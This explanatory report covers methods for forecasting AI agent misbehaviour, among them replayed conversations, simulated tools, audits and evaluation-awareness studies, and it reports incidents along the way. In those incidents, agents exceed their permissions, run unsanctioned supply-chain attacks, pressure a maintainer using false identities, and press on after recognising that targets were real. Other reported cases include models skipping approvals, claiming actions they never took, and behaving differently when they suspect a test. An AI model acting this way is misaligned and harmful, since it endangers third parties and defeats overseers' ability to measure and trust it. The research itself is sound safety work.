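The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from the old rate. Its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success. Deployment simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. It is therefore most useful for detecting that a rate has changed, and it adds noise when the rate has changed little.

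Deployment simulation predicted rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected the old rate for fabricated facts, which had been miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured their own method.

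In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. A developer relying on it would have expected the problem almost to disappear, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The search for new misbehaviours in simulated replies did better on the same problem. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is limited evidence that the search would find other misbehaviours, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period.

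### Separating the causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release.

Suppose a new model misbehaves 12 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 4 times when the developer replays the model's own conversations, and 6 times when the developer replays its predecessor's. The first two rates come from the same model and the same conversations, so the difference is due to the test environment, which lowers the rate by a factor of three. Using the predecessor's conversations instead raises the rate by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 6 is half the real rate.

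For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected. If so, a software difference that no user would have noticed caused a larger error than the change in what users asked.

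The conversations mattered less partly because all four releases were similar chat models from one series. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work if a model's capabilities change suddenly. Misbehaviour also varied over time within each release, often more than it did between releases. Forecasts based on the most recent conversations might therefore be more accurate, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation.

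Models find it hard to recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of traditional tests. The model's reasoning rarely mentioned being tested or overseen in either real or replayed conversations, and the two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. These figures don't measure whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

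### Simulated tools for agents

Past tasks are harder to replay with an agent than with a chat model because an agent's tools depend on the outside world. To repeat a purchasing task from March, the developer would need the prices, stock levels and inbox as they were in March. If the developer connected the new model to live tools instead, the model could make the unauthorised payments that the test is meant to predict.

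Williams and colleagues had a second model write the tool results. They took about 120,000 trajectories in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, a coding agent built on GPT-5.4, and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5. The simulating model could draw on:

- the original trajectory, so that a repeated tool call could get the original result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
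- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

To judge the realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real ending from a pair containing one real and one simulated ending. Without the four aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time, which rose to 49.5%, close to chance, with all four.

That result depends on the judge. The same model simulated the tools and judged them, and the team had improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against this kind of judge. A more capable model might still notice differences. A simulated result, such as a made-up stock level, can also look normal and be wrong. The better evidence is that replaying GPT-5.4 on its own trajectories gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

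Access to the original trajectory also lets the simulator reproduce lost connections and other faults. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The original trajectory is less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one. If a new purchasing agent writes to a supplier that the old one never contacted, the simulator has to invent the reply. Read-only access is also limited, because it covers looking up a price but not placing the order, which carries most of the danger.

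### What the replay leaves out

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If the purchasing agent made an unauthorised payment in one task in 200,000, the customer would see one a month. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. They could rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and even that assumes the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

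The 1.3 million conversations also left out a good deal of real use. They came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded:

- temporary chats and conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- Codex, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface
- conversations with attached files.

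The sample would have excluded a purchasing agent built on GPT-5.4, both because another company had built it and because it read attached invoices. The ChatGPT forecasts also covered only a model's next reply. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve those forecasts, but an agent may make its worst mistake forty steps after the replay starts. A company launching its first agent has no past tasks to replay.

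Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release. They replayed 100,000 of them with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, the method correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

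Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. With the reasoning hidden from the grader, the average error on misalignment categories was 3.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside evaluator could therefore use a collection of public conversations for a rough check on a chat model. Nobody has shown that a similar collection would work for agents.

### When a realistic test reaches real people

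Live tools would remove many of these problems, because real websites change, real services fail and real people reply. But they also let the agent do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 when AISI gave agents live internet access while testing how well they could break into simulated networks.

AISI ran seven models on two networks, 122 times in total. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. To measure the models' full abilities, it also ran them without the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

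In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

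Most of the actions came from one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of its usual rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The five other models did not overstep in any of their runs, but there were so few that this result is consistent with a combined rate of up to 6.6%, even if the runs were independent.

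The test set-up also contributed to the agents exceeding their permissions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the only cause, because agents also exceeded their permissions in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

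AISI points out that the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The runs show that at least two models could behave this way without being told to, but AISI can't say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, including ordinary use, or when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

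A test can also be connected to the real world by accident. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which the agent was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the open internet. Anyone who relied only on the instructions to interpret those runs would have misjudged how realistic and how dangerous the tests were.

AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also checks more carefully that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Each control makes the test somewhat less realistic. If the purchasing agent can reach only ten approved websites during the test, its developer won't learn what it does on other sites.

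### The same behaviour in full simulation

AISI then rebuilt the situation without a live connection. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 model-written scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult cybersecurity task and earlier attempts have failed. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. The agent appeared to have internet access, but other models wrote all the tool results. Most runs began with a summary of the agent's supposed earlier work, which let AISI simulate a late stage of a long task without running all of it. AISI ran each scenario five times, again with the classifiers off.

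Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Souly and colleagues give the same results in whole percentages and note that they tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

These rates may underestimate or overestimate how often the models would attack in the same situation in real use. Some runs reached their limit while the agent was still trying to create a false account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. But Astra may have attacked more readily because it noticed signs of a simulation. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation, and they do not believe that the prompts encouraged the attacks.

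The tests also differed from real use because no user was present. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early trials, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always replied with the same message, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A real supervisor might have refused, and the run would have ended differently. Many companies run agents with nobody watching, though, and an automatic reply is realistic for them.

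Astra attacked outside targets much less often when its instructions were clearer. In the same ten scenarios, it did so in 26 of 50 runs with the ordinary instructions and in 4 of 49 after the researchers added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The line is worth including, but a failure rate of 8% is still too high for it to be the only safeguard.

### Two simulations with opposite rankings

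In OpenAI's own simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the model received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In other tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get round controls. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these results, and it acknowledges that these results are limited by the models' awareness of being tested.

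Both rankings can be correct. OpenAI's simulation used tasks its employees normally give Codex, most of which an agent can probably finish by ordinary means. AISI chose tasks where the agent was stuck. Astra may overstep less often than Sol in routine work but more often when permitted methods have failed.

For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is a day when no approved supplier has the forty monitors needed for an office opening tomorrow. Suppose one task in 1,000 is like this, and the agent breaks a rule in 5% of them. The customer will then see about 10 broken rules a month from this cause alone. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would include only about three like this and would probably miss the problem. A stress test made up only of these tasks could measure the 5% rate, but the developer would still need records of real use to learn how often such tasks occur.

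AISI also investigated whether Mythos 5 had attacked in July only because it took its targets to be part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated tools to replay the most serious run from just before the harmful step. To the agent's summary of its work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person it was targeting was real and unconnected to the test.

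Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although it usually answered that this would harm a real person when the researchers asked it separately. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would cause harm.

This makes it harder to dismiss misbehaviour in a simulation as harmless play. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. But their own experiments were also simulated, so a model could have doubted the added information. They left Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

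### Choosing how much of the test to make real

The purchasing agent's developer doesn't have to choose between a mock office and full access to the company's bank account. It can make one part of the environment real at a time:

| Environment | What becomes more realistic | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mock office with scripted tools | Little beyond the task itself | Almost nothing outside the test |
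| Past tasks with simulated tools | Requests, documents and familiar tool results | The simulator invents wrong replies to new actions |
| Live data, read-only | Current prices, stock and websites | A search or web request carries confidential data out |
| Live tools with hard limits | Errors, delays, people and consequences | Real losses up to the limit |

The limits in the last row have to hold whatever the agent does. If the test account contains £500 and has no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than £500 through it. Email needs its own limit, such as only allowing messages to recipients who have agreed to take part, because a leaked contract can cost far more than the money in the account. The spending limit also rules out large purchases, so the developer has to rely on the less realistic environments to test those.

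A developer can run the same tasks in two environments to see how much the difference between them matters. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Suppose the agent asks for approval when it should in 98% of 300 mock tasks, but in 90% of the same tasks with live tools. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer should stop relying on the mock office to test this behaviour until it finds the cause. This comparison doesn't work for failures as rare as unauthorised payments.

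## Models that judge whether they are being tested

Even if the purchasing agent's developer made the mock office as messy as a real one, the failure rate could still be misleading, because the agent might detect the test and act more carefully. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated suspicion that it is.

Suppose the agent skips a required approval in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 4% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of the mock runs, the developer will measure a skip rate of 1.6% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%). A customer whose tasks never make the agent suspect a test will see a rate of 4%.

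### Recognising, mentioning, reacting and underperforming

People use "evaluation awareness" loosely for several claims about a model, and evidence for one of them doesn't establish the others:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could explain that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can tell tests from real use | It sorts test and real material better than chance | The tests share a format that real tasks lack |
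| It says that it suspects a test | The suspicion appears in its reasoning or answer | The prompt invited the remark |
| It behaves differently because of the suspicion | Its behaviour changes when only the suspicion changes | Tasks that look like tests also differ in other ways |
| It deliberately underperforms | It can do the task but fails on purpose | A poor scaffold, an open refusal or bad luck |

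A model can seem to recognise tests when it only recognises their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) scored open-weight models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Two small models scored 0.68 and 0.64 on chat prompts, but 0.51 and 0.49 once the researchers controlled for benchmark formatting. The best open-weight model in the controlled comparison scored only 0.62.

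A newer model can recognise tests more often than its predecessor but mention them less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

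### Measuring awareness from below and above

Evaluators usually measure stated suspicion by having another model read the agent's reasoning and flag remarks such as "this appears to be a test". The resulting rate is a lower bound on how often the agent suspects a test, since a model can notice one without writing it down. The rate also depends on how much of the reasoning the evaluator can read, and some developers give outsiders only summaries. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a judge model found clear suspicion in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but in only 2.6% of the summarised ones.

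The alternative is to ask the model to compare transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) show a copy of the tested model one transcript from a simulated test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the copy chooses the test. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would have a win rate of 50%.

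Suppose that in each pair a model either recognizes the real transcript or guesses at random. A win rate of w then means that it recognizes the real one in a share 1 − 2w of the pairs, so a win rate of 10% means 80%. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider this measure closer to an upper bound on awareness. The question directs the model's attention to realism and supplies a real transcript for comparison, whereas an agent making a purchase is not asked about realism and has no such transcript.

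The two bounds can be far apart. If the purchasing agent voices suspicion in 5% of mock runs and the win rate is 10%, it may have noticed the test in anywhere from 5% to about 80% of runs. A win rate well above 50% doesn't show perfect realism. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the test as more realistic in 66% of pairs before anyone had improved the tests, so it probably noticed a difference and misread it.

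Detecting suspicion directly from a model's internal activity would narrow the range, but current methods don't seem good enough. Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict which answers had the sign from the model's internal activity, using ten linear probes (simple classifiers) and two newer kinds of tool. None of the methods worked reliably, even though the model was responding to fairly conspicuous cues.

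The experiment provides less evidence about agents, because the model rarely added the sign on agent tasks, even when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation. Under that condition, it added the sign in only 6.3% of cases on one agent benchmark and 0.4% on another.

### How a Petri audit works

Petri is an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model builds a scenario around another. AI companies and outside evaluators use it to look for misbehaviour before a release. An audit runs as follows:

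1. A person writes a seed instruction, such as "find out whether the agent will pay an urgent invoice without approval".
2. A model called the auditor writes a system prompt and an opening message for the target, the model under test.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. The tool doesn't exist, so the auditor makes up the result, for example a payment confirmation.
4. The auditor carries on for a number of turns, playing every person and system the target deals with.
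5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for concerning behaviour, stated suspicion and other properties.

Such an audit puts no real money at risk, and a new scenario needs only a new seed instruction. But another model generates everything the target sees in order to create a particular situation, and targets often detect this. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models' outputs expressed suspicion of being tested in 17–21% of audits. In another study, models rated audits as less realistic than paired transcripts from real use 95% of the time.

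### Two ways to make audits more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to close this gap with two techniques. The first, critique refinement, uses extra computation on everything the auditor writes. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result, a copy of the target criticises the draft as unrealistic, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor went through this loop twice for each of four drafts, and the four resulting versions were compared in a knockout to select one.

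The win rate rose for all four targets. The last column applies the rough assumption that a model either knows or guesses:

| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, critique refinement | Pairs in which the target knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 80%, then 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 96%, then 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 98%, then 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 72%, then 54% |

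This is a substantial gain for Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out the great majority of audits.

The other technique, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside a real coding scaffold such as Claude Code. The target sees the same system prompt and tool definitions as in real use, but the auditor still controls the responses it receives. On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. The improvement was statistically significant for only two of the five targets, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining both techniques gave the highest win rate for every target.

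DISH made audits harder to sort but did not reduce stated suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* offers a possible reason, as it found that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is. An employer's request that a coding agent sabotage a competitor is implausible even in an authentic scaffold. So is a mock office where, in one afternoon, a supplier changes its bank details, the budget holder disappears and the chief executive demands immediate payment.

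Plausible tasks aren't enough by themselves, though. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. The win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with either technique.

#### What realism cost and what it changed

Critique refinement made the audits follow their seed instructions less closely. For audits of GPT-5.5, a judge's adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, a larger drop than for the other targets. The critic caused this drop. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the audit's specific goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 became the critic. Lower adherence can make a result look better than it is. If an audit meant to tempt the purchasing agent into skipping approval turns into an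 ordinary purchase, it will record good behaviour.

The kind of misbehaviour also changed. Ordinary audits usually made the harm obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along more often, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once. In long tasks, it also reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps, which are the failures the purchasing agent's developer is worried about.

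GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell instead. Its worst behaviour in ordinary audits had been taking drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The refined audits never created the situation that provoked such action, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally.

The refined audits changed the requests as well as making them more realistic, so the results don't establish that Sonnet 4.6 had been hiding its bad behaviour in tests it recognised. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, along with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage to near zero. Greater realism can evidently raise or lower a misbehaviour rate.

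Another weakness of critique refinement is that copies of the target help design the target's own test. A model could steer the audit toward harmless scenarios in order to pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the reasoning but did not investigate the possibility.

### Suspicion and unsafe actions in robot control

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks that pair a harmless instruction with a hidden hazard. In one, the model must prepare a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task comes in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In early versions, models met the hazard immediately and often suspected a test, so Alt placed one or two ordinary tasks before it.

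The three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when their reasoning contained suspicion of a test:

| Model | Episodes with stated suspicion | Unsafe, with suspicion | Unsafe, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 24% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8% | 57% | 63% |

The three closed models almost never mentioned that they might be in a test, but Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries of its reasoning and the two GPT models seldom returned any. Alt warns that if the pattern holds more generally, simulation tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely once deployed.

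Much of the pattern arises because the models voiced suspicion more often in settings where they were less often unsafe. DeepSeek voiced suspicion in 61% of the chats about an imagined robot, where it was unsafe 2% of the time, but in only 29% of the simulator episodes, where it was unsafe 80% of the time. Even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, Alt's counts would give unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without. The differences between settings therefore account for nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's 15-point gap, a similar share of Kimi K3's and all of Qwen's.

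What remains might be due to suspicion of being tested or to differences between the tasks. Such suspicion doesn't always make a model safer. In one bleach episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

### Experiments that change the suspicion

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have tried to change the suspicion while keeping the task the same. One method is activation steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model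 voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more.

If a model behaves worse after a pattern linked to suspicion is suppressed, suspicion may have been keeping it in line, but the pattern may also have supported good behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of overlap. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that voiced suspicion and the rest of the reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their average level for sentences that did not voice suspicion. The rate of stated suspicion had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, and it fell to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

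In the model QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests, even in runs where the model had not said it suspected a test. Feng and colleagues estimate that stated suspicion accounted for only 4–10% of the drop. When they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal, the drop shrank by about half, which suggests that this half came from weakening refusal itself.

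A steering experiment that makes an agent misbehave more may therefore exaggerate the effect of suspicion, but it is still a useful warning that the agent's good behaviour is fragile.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews other studies of how models behave when they write in their reasoning that they may be being tested. The results are mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared runs with and without this written suspicion, and also edited it into the reasoning of open-weight models. They found that it had limited effect on behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. Editing the text may leave unwritten suspicion in place, so a small effect from the edits doesn't rule out a larger effect from awareness as a whole. The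 review also describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though they didn't voice any suspicion.

A model that behaves differently when it judges that it is being tested may be doing what it thinks the tester expects, rather than scheming. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with patterns related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with patterns related to scheming. The developer's measured failure rate is wrong in both cases, but the risk after release differs, because an agent that conforms to a tester's expectations might also conform to those of a careful customer.

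### Deliberate underperformance

An agent that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested is trying to look good. This differs from sandbagging in the strict sense, which means deliberately underperforming to look less able.

Suppose a tester asks the purchasing agent to get round the approval step, and it succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts. The tester then describes the same tasks as routine maintenance of the payment system, and the agent succeeds in 20 of 100. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but sandbagging is only one of several other possible explanations. The agent may have openly refused in the first version, or the new description may have contained a helpful hint. To show that the agent failed deliberately, the tester would have to find runs in which it appeared to try but made mistakes it doesn't make elsewhere, and show that such runs were more common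 when a low score benefited it.

Evidence that strong is rare. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related possibility, that models were hiding a tendency towards self-preservation. If they were, suppressing their awareness of the test should have raised their self-preservation scores, but it didn't in either of the two models examined. Steering one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards awareness did lower its score, from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model could evidently behave differently when it suspected a test, but there was little sign that it did so in the ordinary runs, where words indicating awareness appeared only 0.8% of the time.

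Without such an experiment, a good score can be impossible to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed awareness in 42.6% of cases and had a self-preservation score of only 12.7%. It may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or it may have concealed a stronger one, and the study could not distinguish the two.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs. In each incident, a model that had been told it was in a sealed simulation used a misconfigured connection to break into a real organisation's systems.

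Three different models were involved, and they handled the evidence differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and stopped in none of them for that reason.
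- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

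Mythos 5's reasons are worrying for anyone who plans to release an agent. It didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates it encountered, and it took the 2026 date on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. A released agent always works at a later date than its training data, so it will keep meeting unfamiliar dates and organisations. If the purchasing agent mistook one real task in 1,000 for an exercise, it would do so 200 times a month, and it might then be careless with real money.

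To calculate how often Claude models mistake reality for a test, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs in which a model encountered real systems, so the figure of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) doesn't measure that rate. Anthropic also cautions against reading much into the newest model's better conduct, because the incidents were isolated and were not a controlled comparison.

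Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models had false information and an instruction to attack. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the evidence only partly supports it. Opus 4.7 continued after working out the truth. Mythos 5 also kept attacking in AISI's simulated replay, despite signs that its target was a real person.

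Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards for these tests and says they would have blocked the behaviour in its released models. Such safeguards work whether or not the agent thinks the situation is real. For example, a payment service can reject unapproved payments even if the agent thinks the money is fake.

### Whether to trust good behaviour in tests

Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models "rarely appear to game the evaluations". They therefore think that testers who want to find as much misbehaviour as possible should, for now, use extra computation for longer audits with more attempts rather than for realism. When they gave the auditor up to 235 turns over several attempts, the worst attempt showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits. The limited effects that Knecht and colleagues found fit this view.

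Apollo Research (2026) argues that developers and governments can't rely on behavioural tests, because a system that can both deceive and recognise evaluations might appear harmless in every test and behave differently after release. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal activity. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would itself benefit from this access, and the probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried suggest that access alone won't solve the problem yet. But the concern is reasonable. According to the online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos has already behaved as if aware of a test without any trace of that awareness in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that stated suspicion of being tested rose substantially in the open model OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a common way to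 train agents.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A model's awareness of being tested matters mainly when the test finds no misbehaviour, because behaviour alone can't prove that the model has no hidden tendency to misbehave.

The purchasing agent's developer can at least measure how its own agent reacts to signs that it is being tested. It could run each scenario in two versions, identical except that one includes an obvious cue, such as a customer called "Test Company Ltd", and compare the failure rates. If the agent skips approvals in 1% of runs with the cue and 4% without it, the developer would need about 420 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were one in 1,000 with the cue and two in 1,000 without it, the developer would need about 23,500 runs of each version for the same chance.

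If the agent behaves the same with and without the cue, that is reassuring only if it took the plain version for real work. An agent that had already recognised the mock office as a test would have learned nothing new from the cue. The developer should therefore first check whether the agent can tell the plain runs from real ones, or build the scenarios from replayed real tasks, since replayed chats proved hard to recognise as tests.

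## Failures that appear only in operation

A test of the purchasing agent can miss failures whose causes don't exist until customers use the agent, even if the test has enough runs, a sound grader and a mock office that the agent takes for a real one. For example, employees might learn over several months that the agent asks fewer questions when a request mentions the finance director, and start mentioning her in every request. An operation-only failure depends on a condition that only real use creates, so a tester could include that condition only by guessing it in advance.

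A failure appears only in operation if the developer could not have created the conditions for it before release, with what it knew then. Many failures discovered after release don't fit this definition. If an agent forgets a spending limit after 400 steps and no test run had more than 50, for example, a longer test would have caught the fault. Failures like this call for better tests, while the developer has to monitor the agent in use to find those that appear only in operation. Once someone has recorded such a failure, developers can often turn it into a regression test.

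### How operation causes new failures

An agent can lose its instructions during a long task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it compresses or drops older material. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, prompts the agent to save anything important before compressing or dropping text. Suppose the purchasing agent's software compresses its text every 100 steps, with a 2% chance each time of dropping the instruction "never pay a deposit". A 50-step test would end before the first compression, but after 2,000 steps there is a 33% chance that the instruction is gone. A test with longer tasks would reveal this failure.

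A more persistent agent has more chances to do harm. If each attempt to get past an obstacle has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, an agent that gives up after three attempts has about a 3% chance of breaking a rule at least once. An agent that makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance. A newer model can therefore be more dangerous than its predecessor just because it gives up later. Longer tests also help with this problem, provided they include tasks on which the agent gets stuck.

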